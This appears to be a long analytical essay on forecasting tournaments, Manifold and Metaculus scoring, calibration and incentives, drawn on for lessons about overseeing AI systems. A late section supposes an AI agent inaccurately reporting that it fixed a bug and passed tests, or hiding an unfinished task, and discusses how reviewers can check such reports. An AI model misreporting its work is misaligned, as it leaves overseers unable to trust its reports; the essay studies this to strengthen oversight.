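Teamwork usually improved accuracy more than training did. Among untrained forecasters in Year 2, teamwork cut the last-week score from 0.26 to 0.16. On a yes/no question, those scores correspond to giving 64% and 72% to the outcome that occurred. Training cut the score only to 0.24 for people working alone. In Year 1, seeing the crowd's forecasts seems to have helped trained people much more than untrained ones by the last week, perhaps because the training module had taught them to average estimates.

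These raw averages do not adjust for people choosing which questions to answer and when. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared forecasters' scores within each question. Training and teamwork still helped, even after a further adjustment for how early and how often people forecast.

Team members were also coached in how to explain a forecast and how to criticise someone else's, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of discussion from that of coaching. Moore and colleagues suspect that the teams worked well because their members were neither friends nor coworkers and had no shared purpose except accuracy. They had little reason to keep quiet for the sake of harmony. Staff who review a model for the company that sells it are colleagues and share interests besides accuracy. They could exchange reasons in the same way, but without outcomes to check their judgments against, nobody could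 tell whether discussion had made them more accurate or only made them agree more.

Much of the gain seems to have come from consistency. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers later divided forecasting error into bias, missing information and noise, or random scatter in judgements. *Forecasting Accuracy*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, summarises their paper as showing that most known ways of improving forecasts work by reducing noise, with training reducing it slightly and teamwork a good deal. That is mildly encouraging for oversight pools, because an organiser can measure some of the noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same item to several raters or to the same rater twice.

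Better forecasting methods did not produce better scores on every question. One question in Year 1 asked whether government forces would be in a fatal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained forecasters working alone. Anyone who judged the two groups on that question alone would have picked the wrong one. An AI company could make the same mistake if it learns how only a handful of its reviewers' decisions turned out.

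Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained individuals and found that training, which never took more than an hour, improved Brier scores in all four years, by 10% in Year 1, 12% in Year 2, 6% in Year 3 and 7% in Year 4. Excluding everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer weakens their analysis. In Year 1 that left 152 untrained people but only 119 with probability training, when random assignment should have produced groups of similar size. If the training drove away less committed people, some of the gain came from selecting more committed forecasters. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Mellers and colleagues found a clear benefit in Year 1 when they analysed nearly all the poll forecasters.

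### Superforecasters

After Year 1, the researchers took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them into teams of their own. The 60 superforecasters, five from each condition (including the markets), formed five teams of 12. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that the project picked them only by their rank at the end of a season, which usually had more than 100 questions.

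The superforecasters kept their lead after being chosen for their past accuracy. Groups chosen this way usually fall back towards the average, because some of their members were lucky. In the last week of a question, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. Those scores correspond to assigning probabilities of about 81% and 72% to the actual outcome. The superforecasters were also well ahead in the first week, when there was less news to follow.

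Promotion was not random, so the gap between 0.07 and 0.16 mixes selection with everything that changed after promotion. The superforecasters gained a flattering title and very able teammates. Those who had worked alone in Year 1 also gained a team, and in the last week of Year 2 the difference between working alone and in an ordinary team was about 0.10. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The organisers concluded in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They could have measured the size of each part by promoting a random half of the top 4% and leaving the other half where they were.

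Other data from the project show that selection alone has some effect. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left out the superforecasters and ranked the remaining forecasters after 25 questions had closed. They then followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the other 174 questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, although nobody had promoted either group.

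Atanasov and Himmelstein add that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how an organiser collects or combines their forecasts. This suggests that AI developers should put effort into finding good judges. Good Judgment needed months of settled questions to identify good forecasters. A developer could test each rater on 100 items with known answers in a day or two, but would learn only which raters do well on cases that someone has already been able to decide.

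### Calibration

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over the project's first three years, leaving out the superforecasters. For each forecast, they took the outcome the person thought most likely, then compared the probabilities given to these outcomes with how often they occurred. They report overconfidence of 3% in their abstract, but the averages in their results show a gap of 2.1 percentage points, with people 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time.

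| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by making forecasters less confident, and teamwork mainly by making them right more often. Together they reduced overconfidence to about 1%. Forecasters did worst when they claimed certainty. Events they called 100% likely happened only 84% of the time, while events they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time. Many of these failures came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened.

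Even untrained people working alone were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 in a review of earlier studies. The forecasters were well calibrated from the start. Moore and colleagues looked for signs that they had learned calibration from their regular scores, which other calibrated groups such as weather forecasters also get, but found none. If the scores had taught them calibration, those with three years' experience should have been better calibrated than newcomers, but the two groups were about equal.

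That result weakens the case for feedback as the main cause of calibration but does not rule it out. Knowing that a score is coming may make people careful before they receive one. Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, argues that tournaments press people to face their errors, while ordinary debate gives them many ways to hide failed forecasts. The recruits may also have been well calibrated before they joined. Moore and colleagues say they can tell little from their data about which explanation is right.

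### Traits and habits of accurate forecasters

Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured how well traits, conditions and habits predicted accuracy among their 743 forecasters. A lower Brier score is better, so a negative correlation in the table means that people with more of the attribute tended to be more accurate.

| | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
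| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |
| Open-mindedness (questionnaire) | −0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | 0.07 (not significant) |

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the differences in accuracy between people, and training and teamwork for about 12%. The number of forecasts per question and the time spent on them accounted for 29%. All these measures together explained 41%. People's behavior during the tournament therefore predicted their accuracy much better than their earlier test scores did.

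Some of the benefit of updating comes from the scoring method. The project averaged each person's error over all the days after their first forecast, so someone who updated after important news scored better than an equally shrewd person who did not. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared. Frequent updating is therefore a sign of diligence more than foresight, though diligence is valuable in a crowd whose forecast has to be right every day. A rater who judges a chatbot's answer only once has no similar chance to improve that judgment.

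Chang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure forecasters' motivation, and found that neither open-mindedness nor "grit", a measure of perseverance, reliably predicted accuracy. Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their expertise on each question, and those who rated themselves highly were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. Giving more weight to self-declared experts may therefore not improve a crowd's forecasts.

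The superforecasters did far more work than their fee required. In Year 2 they answered 95 questions on average and made 7.8 forecasts on each, or roughly 740 forecasts in the season, although answering 25 questions was enough to earn the fee. Members of ordinary teams answered 61 questions and made 1.6 forecasts on each, or about 100 in all. Money cannot explain the superforecasters' extra effort, because they were not paid for it. Interest in world affairs could explain it, but so could pride in the title, a wish to climb the leaderboard or loyalty to teammates.

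### The untested fee and leaderboard

The project did not test the effect of the flat fee or the leaderboard, because everyone who answered enough questions got the fee and everyone could see a leaderboard. It had no group whose members worked unpaid, earned money for accuracy or saw only their own scores. The teams' leaderboard originally ranked people against their own teammates. The researchers feared this would set teammates against each other, so in Year 3 they replaced it with a ranking of whole teams. But they changed it for every team at once, and the questions were also new that year, so the two leaderboards can't be compared fairly.

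The fee was the same in every condition, so it cannot explain why teams beat individuals or why trained people beat untrained ones. It may still have affected the accuracy of the whole crowd. People were paid only at the end of a season, and the $100 bonus rewarded them for coming back. Both arrangements probably helped keep attrition low, so the low attrition is weak evidence that people stayed because they loved forecasting.

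Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, nevertheless attributed the forecasters' success mainly to love of the task. Asked in Inverse's *The Ability to Predict the Future Is Just Another Skill* why ordinary Americans had made better predictions than intelligence analysts, he replied, "It was intrinsic motivation," adding that they saw forecasting as a skill worth cultivating. He may be right, but amateurs and analysts differ in much more than their motives. The size of the amateurs' lead is also unclear. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* puts the superforecasters about 30% ahead of the intelligence community. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters*, from the US think tank IFP, reports that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant.

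### Volunteers and paid recruits in the next tournament

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, came closer to a test of pay. One research group used unpaid volunteers in 2018 and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in 2019. The workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, ran most of their analysis on both crowds. They could not fairly compare the crowds' accuracy, because the volunteers had 188 questions and the paid workers had 398 different ones.

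They could, however, compare what predicted accuracy in the two crowds. In both, people who had forecast well tended to keep doing so. Once 20 questions had closed, people's records predicted their later accuracy better than the tests they had taken at the start. An organiser can therefore find skilled judges among people who come for the money. On a political quiz, the paid workers were overconfident by 15 percentage points and the volunteers by 2. But the paid workers took a shorter quiz, and only 11% of them had a degree, so pay may not have caused the difference.

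The volunteers' season also shows how much an unpaid crowd can shrink through self-selection before anyone calculates a score. Of the 1,939 people who signed up and completed a long set of tests, only 559 made any forecasts, and 326, about one in six of those recruited, made five or more.

Himmelstein and colleagues tested several ways of weighting the volunteers' forecasts on 64 later questions. The unweighted crowd had a Brier score of 0.271 on the scale from 0 to 2. Giving more weight to people with good records lowered it to 0.238 at best. Weights based only on background details and tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge did almost as well, at 0.239. The researchers used 64 earlier questions with known outcomes to decide how much each test should count. An AI developer could give its reviewers similar tests before they judged any cases, but it would also need some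 settled cases to learn which tests identify good reviewers.

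## Manifold

Anyone can ask a question on Manifold, a play-money site founded in 2021, whereas IARPA chose the questions in its tournaments. The person who asks a question usually also decides how it turned out. This openness has produced a large public record of where a play-money crowd forecasts well or poorly.

### How a question gets a price

The user who creates a market writes the question, sets an opening probability and a closing date, and later declares the answer. The creator may also bet on it. Users bet with mana, the site's own currency, mostly against an automated market maker. This program will always sell "yes" or "no" shares at some price, so a user can bet even when no one else is trading.

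Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out the pricing rule. The market maker holds a pool of y yes shares and n no shares. Each share pays 1 mana if its side wins, and the displayed probability is n/(n + y). When a trader spends x mana on yes, the program adds x shares of each kind to the pool. It then gives the trader q yes shares, just enough to return the product of the two holdings to its old value:

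(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 50%. A trader who spends 100 mana on yes gets about 191 shares and pushes the price to 54.8%. If the pool held only 100 of each, the same bet would buy 150 shares and push the price to 80%, so one person can change the price a lot in a small market. Manifold uses a slightly more general version of the rule for markets that don't open at 50%.

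### Mana, charity and cash

Traders can't turn mana into cash. Manifold's FAQ describes them as competing for "social prestige", and the site gives them leaderboards, leagues and charts of their calibration.

Money has played a part, though. Users could once convert mana into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar, and they had raised $316,000 by May 2024. When Manifold announced that it would cut the rate to a tenth of its value, it briefly let users keep donating at the old rate. The value of donations to the most popular charity rose more than 200-fold in a week. Users clearly cared about the donations, but their rush to beat the deadline doesn't show that charity had made them better forecasters.

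The company cut the rate because it wanted to offer cash prizes. Manifold's *Why pivot* told users that the site "isn't working as a business" and that real money could save it. In September 2024, Manifold introduced markets in Sweepcash, a second currency that winners could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Five months later, it announced that it would end them. Its chief executive wrote to investors that too few people had used the markets, that they had made the site confusing, and that looser US regulation now favoured rivals such as Kalshi.

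In November 2026, Manifold was a play-money site again. A market page from that month, *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, offers newcomers 1,000 mana and links to real-money trading on MNX, a separate exchange started by two of Manifold's co-founders, according to Digital Today. It is less clear whether mana can still go to charity. Osieczanek's *Manifold Markets Review* says it can, but in early 2026 a user's market on Manifold listed charitable conversion among the changes the site might make.

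### Calibration and the lean towards "yes"

Manifold's *Calibration* reports a Brier score of 0.174 from about 90,000 sampled trades on questions with at least 15 traders. It doesn't give the scale, but if the scale runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better, always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Questions with more trades count for more because the sample is drawn from trades rather than questions.

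In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) took a random sample of 6,272 markets on outside events such as elections, sport and technology releases, and gave each market equal weight. Final prices averaged 42.8%, close to the 41.9% of markets that resolved "yes". But a final price often reflects news that has already settled the question. For markets on outside events opened since the start of 2025, the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.183 one day after opening and 0.062 at the close.

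In Manifold's early years, users complained that its prices leaned towards "yes". Judging by later data, they were right about young markets. About 90% of the sampled markets opened at the default of 50%, which was too high for questions that resolved "yes" only 42% of the time. After a day of trading, prices were still 5.5 percentage points too high. A day before the close, the gap had shrunk to 0.2 points. It therefore makes sense to adjust a new market's price down a little, but not the price of a market about to close.

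### When users ask about themselves

Many users open markets on their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that observers, who pay more attention to how such plans usually turn out, are less optimistic. A crowd betting on someone else's goals should therefore be close to calibrated, or even slightly pessimistic.

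Chen and colleagues tested this on 6,150 markets in which 1,660 users had asked about their own futures. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved "yes", a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 9.4 points among markets that closed between 20% and 80%, where the outcome was still in doubt. When Chen and colleagues compared markets by the same creators at the same price level, those about the creator were still 1.9 points more optimistic than those about the world, so differences between users do not explain the gap.

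The table shows how many points too high the prices were at different times. The last column compares personal and outside markets at the same price, and includes only markets whose creators never traded in them.

| | Personal markets | Outside events | Extra optimism in personal markets, creator never traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At opening | 4.8 | 7.6 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| After one hour | 8.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
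| After one day | 9.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One week before the close | 6.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| One day before the close | 5.0 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Final price | 4.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

The extra optimism came from observers' trades, mostly within a day. In markets on outside events, human observers pushed the price down by an average of 4.5 points on the first day, towards the rate at which such events happen. In markets on personal goals, they pushed it down by only 0.8 points, and in those where the creator never traded, they pushed it up by 0.7.

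Much of the later correction came from the people the markets were about. Between opening and close, trading moved the prices of personal markets 27.8 points towards the eventual outcome, and the creators' own orders accounted for 10.6 of those points, or 38%. In markets on outside events, creators accounted for 9% of the movement. Nearly half of the creators' contribution to personal markets came on the last day, when they often knew how things had gone and some could still change the result. They also usually decided what counted as success, so some of their apparent foresight may reflect their control over how the market was resolved.

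Some observers were programs. They made about 20% of observers' purchases in personal markets, and on balance their orders moved prices 1.5 points away from the outcome. They bought the winning side 17.5 points less often than strangers in the same market did. But the programs don't explain the optimism. When Chen and colleagues kept only markets where programs made less than a fifth of the purchases, the difference between personal and outside markets was still 2.8 points, down from 3.5.

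### Wishful thinking or missing information

Observers may have wanted the person to succeed. They may also have known little beyond the stated goal and taken the goal as evidence of what would happen. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of both.

If observers were hoping on the person's behalf, they should have underpriced outcomes the person feared, such as a relapse or an illness. A keyword search found 294 such markets. Their prices averaged 27.7% and the events happened 27.2% of the time, so these outcomes were neither overpriced nor underpriced by much on average. Labels from two human coders gave an estimated underpricing of 4.2 points, but that estimate depends largely on nine questions and its margin of error includes zero. The test also can't separate the two explanations well, because most feared outcomes don't happen, and an observer who hopes for the person would bet against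 them just as one who knows the odds would.

If the bias comes from goodwill, friends should be more biased than strangers, but if it comes from missing information, friends should forecast better because they know more. Observers who had dealt with the person on Manifold before did about as well as strangers. Chen and colleagues count this in favour of missing information, although by their own earlier reasoning, that explanation predicts better forecasts from people with more contact. The result is weak evidence for either explanation because past contact on a website is a poor measure of friendship.

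The evidence is stronger for missing information than for goodwill as the reason the forecasts were inaccurate. Final prices had a Brier score of 0.105 in personal markets, against 0.049 for outside events. Most of the difference came from poorer resolution, meaning that prices in personal markets separated successes from failures less well. If goodwill had only added a few points to every price, a formula could have subtracted them. Chen and colleagues fitted such a correction to markets from before 2025, but it improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, which may have been due to chance.

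But ignorance alone doesn't explain why the forecasts tended to be too high, because a stranger who knows nothing about a user can still know that fewer than half of these markets resolve "yes". Chen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether observers shared the user's hopes or trusted the user's plan. To find out, a researcher could give all observers the same information and vary how much they care about the user.

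### A five-point push

Personal markets attract small crowds, with a median of nine observers. Manifold says its calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders, and it argues that markets resist manipulation because anyone who corrects a wrong price can profit. Rasooly and Rozzi made prices wrong on purpose to test how fast they would be corrected.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they made no trades. Every market had at least 10 traders and had been open for more than a week. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana (two dollars at the time) to move.

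The bets opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap would have closed if traders had fully corrected the prices.

| | Gap between the groups (points) | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the bets | 10 | 0% |
| After one week | 7.5 | 25% |
| After 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| After 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the push in a week, while the rest undid 17%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and markets with more traders may also differ in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, 63% of the push remained after a week. Recent activity made a clearer difference, as markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours undid about half of the push and the others undid about a fifth.

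Rasooly and Rozzi had built a model that may explain why the effects last. In their simulations, 11 traders with widely differing beliefs undid 40% of a push to the price before prices settled, and 61 traders undid 82%. If traders took the market price as their own belief, they undid none of it. The experiment offers some support for the model. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find a separate estimate, recovered 47% in a week, compared with 23% for the others. This difference could also be chance (p = 0.096).

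Prices also failed to recover fully when cash was at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Sweepcash markets with pushes of 4 points, and 4.6 points of the initial 8-point gap remained after six days. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier, and play-money markets with recent trading recovered at a similar rate.

The experiment doesn't contradict Manifold's good calibration. If a price is exactly right, moving it by 5 percentage points adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. Random errors in both directions also largely cancel out in a calibration chart. But a manipulator would repeatedly push one market in the same direction, which would hardly change the site's average.

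### Reviewing an AI system's account of its own work

An AI agent that reports it has fixed a bug and passed every test is in a similar position to a Manifold user who says their thesis will be done by Friday. In both cases, the one making the claim has the most information about it, and other people have to judge whether it is true.

Of Manifold's problems, having too few participants is the most likely to recur in AI oversight, because a developer pays for every extra opinion and may settle for one or two per report. Adding reviewers would only partly help. On Manifold, personal markets with at least 15 observers were still 2.3 points more optimistic than outside markets of that size. Reviewers may also adopt an earlier verdict if they can see it, as traders seem to have done with the planted prices, so they should record their own view before seeing anyone else's.

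Staff who built the system, or whose company sells it, may feel goodwill towards it, but outsiders whose job is to find faults are less likely to. The Manifold data don't prove that goodwill caused the optimism, so replacing friendly reviewers with neutral ones might not make reviews less optimistic. Neutral reviewers can also take a confident report at face value.

Whether the information stays private depends on what reviewers are allowed to see. Strangers on Manifold can't watch someone write a thesis, but an AI agent's work usually leaves code, logs and test results. Reviewers who see only the agent's summary are in the same position as those strangers, while reviewers who can open the files and run the tests themselves need the agent's account only for things that leave no record, such as why it skipped a step.

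Developers also can't count on the late correction that Manifold's users supplied. Those users could win mana by betting on what they knew, even if that meant betting against their own success. An AI system has no such reason to reveal an unfinished task unless its developer has trained it to. Manifold lets people decide whether they met their own goals, but a developer that let the system decide whether its own report was true would have nothing to score the reviewers against.

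## Metaculus

Metaculus members forecast without betting real or play money. They enter a probability, change it as often as they like while the question is open, and get a score afterwards. A good score can earn a place on a leaderboard and sometimes a small prize. According to Metaculus (2026), the autumn 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup, the site's regular contest, has a prize pool of $5,000, plus $2,500 if the crowd beats a guest forecaster. The spring Cup drew 1,130 people, and with that many entrants $5,000 comes to less than $5 each. Metaculus therefore shows how well a crowd can forecast for reputation.

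### The community prediction

Metaculus's community prediction is the median of members' current forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. A median is the middle value, so a few absurd forecasts barely move it. On Manifold, by contrast, one person with enough mana can move a price a long way.

Unlike markets and the Good Judgment Project's formulas, Metaculus doesn't give forecasters with good records more weight in this median. Giving recent forecasts more weight may partly make up for that. In the Good Judgment Project, people who updated often were the most accurate, so favouring recent forecasts probably favours good forecasters too.

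According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the community prediction is better than most of the forecasts that go into it because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often. Members could therefore get decent scores by copying it. On many tournament questions, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after the question opens, so the first forecasters have to form their own estimates.

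### From points to peer scores

Until November 2023, Metaculus awarded points based on how a forecast compared with both a fixed baseline and other members' forecasts. Most forecasts earned something. In February 2022, Astral Codex Ten showed a forecast on whether Russia would invade Ukraine that would gain 58 points if it did and 32 if it did not. A perfect answer to that question was worth about 200 points, four times as much as a lazy one. At that rate, a forecaster who gives 360 lazy answers in an hour earns about 90 times as many points as one who spends the hour getting a single answer right.

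The leaderboard still contained many excellent forecasters, perhaps because few people cared enough to exploit the rules. The blog's author had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score in conversation. If the points brought so little reputation, wanting it probably wasn't the main reason the crowd forecast well.

Two scores replaced the points. Both use the natural logarithm of p, the probability a member gave to the outcome that happened. For a yes/no question, the definitions from Metaculus work out as follows:

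Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among all other forecasters)

The baseline score is 0 for someone who says 50% and 100 for someone who is certain and right. The table shows both scores for three people who forecast the same event.

| Forecast | Baseline score if it happens | Peer score if it happens | Baseline score if it doesn't | Peer score if it doesn't |
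|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.8 | 37.9 | −132.2 | −80.5 |
| 60% | 26.3 | −5.3 | −32.2 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −32.6 | 0 | 57.0 |

Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects about 28 baseline points for forecasting 80%, 21 for 90%, and −34 for 99%. The baseline score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. But it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. When the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier score, while their baseline scores are −564 and −897. Metaculus chose a logarithmic score because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

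Metaculus averages each member's score over the whole life of the question, counting zero for the time before their first forecast. Suppose a question stays open for five days and the event happens. A member who says 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth gets daily scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days also count as zero. Otherwise members could game a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only as "yes", so they could start with forecasts near 100% and lower them towards the deadline.

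The baseline leaderboard still favours people who answer a lot of questions, because it adds up their scores. Metaculus did this on purpose, so that members could raise their score with time and effort as well as skill. Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a careless forecaster who answers everything should expect to lose points. Peer scores also penalise members for helping others, because posting a useful document in the comments improves rivals' forecasts and so lowers the poster's own score. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, team members gained from sharing what they knew.

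### The published record and the Manifold comparison

Metaculus's overall accuracy figures are hard to interpret. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a forum post, reported a Brier score of 0.126 for the crowd. A reader later tried to reproduce the number from the site's track-record page and got 0.092, apparently also on the 0-to-1 scale. A low score may also just mean the questions were easy, so it helps to compare sites on the same questions.

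A Metaculus employee compared the accuracy of Metaculus and Manifold on the 64 resolved yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time both versions were open, Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. In a paired test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 7,600, but the test assumes the questions are independent, and many were about the war in Ukraine. The bot's operator had also chosen the questions by personal preference.

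Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions, and one commenter thought that some of the Manifold markets had probably attracted fewer than ten trades. The comparison therefore shows only that a busy poll beat a quiet play-money market, not that reputation beats play money. Still, Manifold's traders could have looked up the Metaculus forecast and won mana by betting on it, and too few did to close the gap.

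### How a ranking can spoil honest forecasts

Even under a proper scoring rule, honesty doesn't always give the best chance of finishing first.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and only the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 70%, they tie, and each has a 0.1 chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them says 100% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 0.7, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.42 to 0.60 on the 0-to-2 scale.

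The others can work this out too. If a second forecaster says 100%, the two split the 0.7 chance of winning. Once enough people say 100%, the next does better by saying 0% and hoping the event doesn't happen. When seven say 100% and three say 0%, nobody can gain by switching, because each wins with probability 0.1, the same as if all had been honest. The mean of their forecasts is still 70%, but the median, the kind of average Metaculus publishes, is 100%.

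In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest of this kind between two forecasters who cared partly about their score and partly about beating each other. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), they found that such forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. In a later model by Lichtendahl and others, exaggeration made the plain mean of the forecasts more accurate, which makes sense if the mean of honest forecasts is too close to 50%. But an organiser can correct for that caution with a formula, as the Good Judgment Project did, and the better formulas work best with honest forecasts.

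People do play this way when the prize is worth it. In 2017, Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, ran one on the US college basketball championship. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project's boards, which listed only the top 10%, created a similar incentive, though across a hundred or more questions.

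### What the remedies cost

Asking more questions makes large exaggerations a poor strategy. Suppose the ten forecasters answer a series of unrelated questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes", and nine of them are always honest. The table gives the tenth forecaster's chance of winning, which would be 10% if she were honest too.

| Number of questions | She always says 100% | She always says 71% |
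|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 46% |

Even over 100 questions, she gains by exaggerating her forecasts slightly, since that breaks the tie in her favour nearly half the time. But nine identical rivals are an extreme case, and a one-point exaggeration does almost no damage. Asking more questions takes more time, both for the forecasters and for whoever writes and resolves the questions. A company that ranked its AI reviewers on ten known-answer items would save that time but leave them with a reason to overstate their confidence.

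Paying everyone in proportion to a proper score removes the incentive to exaggerate, at least for people who want to maximise their expected payment. But it requires many small payments and attracts less attention than a jackpot. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have attracted as much attention without its $1 million prize. Cautious people may also respond in unintended ways, as Luckner's students did when they traded badly under proportional pay.

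Metaculus adds up each member's peer scores over a tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Members with negative totals get nothing. Squaring encourages people to answer every question and to do so early, but it also rewards luck, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. A member might average 5 points per question, with a standard deviation of 30. Over 50 unrelated questions, roughly the length of a Metaculus Cup, the square of the mean total is 62,500 and the variance is 45,000, so luck accounts for 42% of the expected square. Over 500 questions, it accounts for 7%.

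That is why Metaculus can call the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions. Since June 2025, it has also paid no prizes below $50, to save on administration. This gives a member on course to win $45 another reason to gamble.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. They proposed a lottery in which forecaster i, out of n, wins with probability

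1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the other forecasters)

where R is 1 minus the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. In the example with ten forecasters, the one who says 100% now cuts her chance of winning from 10% to 9.1%. And because a better chance of the prize is worth having however cautious someone is, the lottery also avoids the trouble Luckner had with fear of loss.

However, the lottery rarely picks the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so someone who is always right in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

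But that can take a very long time. Suppose one of ten forecasters has a Brier score 0.05 better than the other nine, who are equally good. She would need about 26,000 questions to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead of any particular rival. An ordinary ranking would give her the same chance after about 64 questions, if the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question.

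An organiser who mainly wants honest forecasts could use the lottery, but one who also wants to find good forecasters would do better to ask many questions and keep payments close to proportional.

### Bots catch up with the professionals

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots and compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten hand-picked Pro Forecasters. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is the bots' peer score against the professionals, so zero means the two teams did equally well. The last column converts this score into the probability that the bots gave the actual outcome, on average, when the professionals gave it 70%.

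| Season | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) | 70% |

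The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. Individual professionals kept a small edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

Wilson (2026) found in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the professionals also did better on 64% of the 99 spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The two teams evidently made different mistakes, so combining their forecasts might be more accurate than using either team's alone.

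Choosing the bots mattered more than having a lot of them. In summer, the ten best scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus chose the ten by their track record on other questions.

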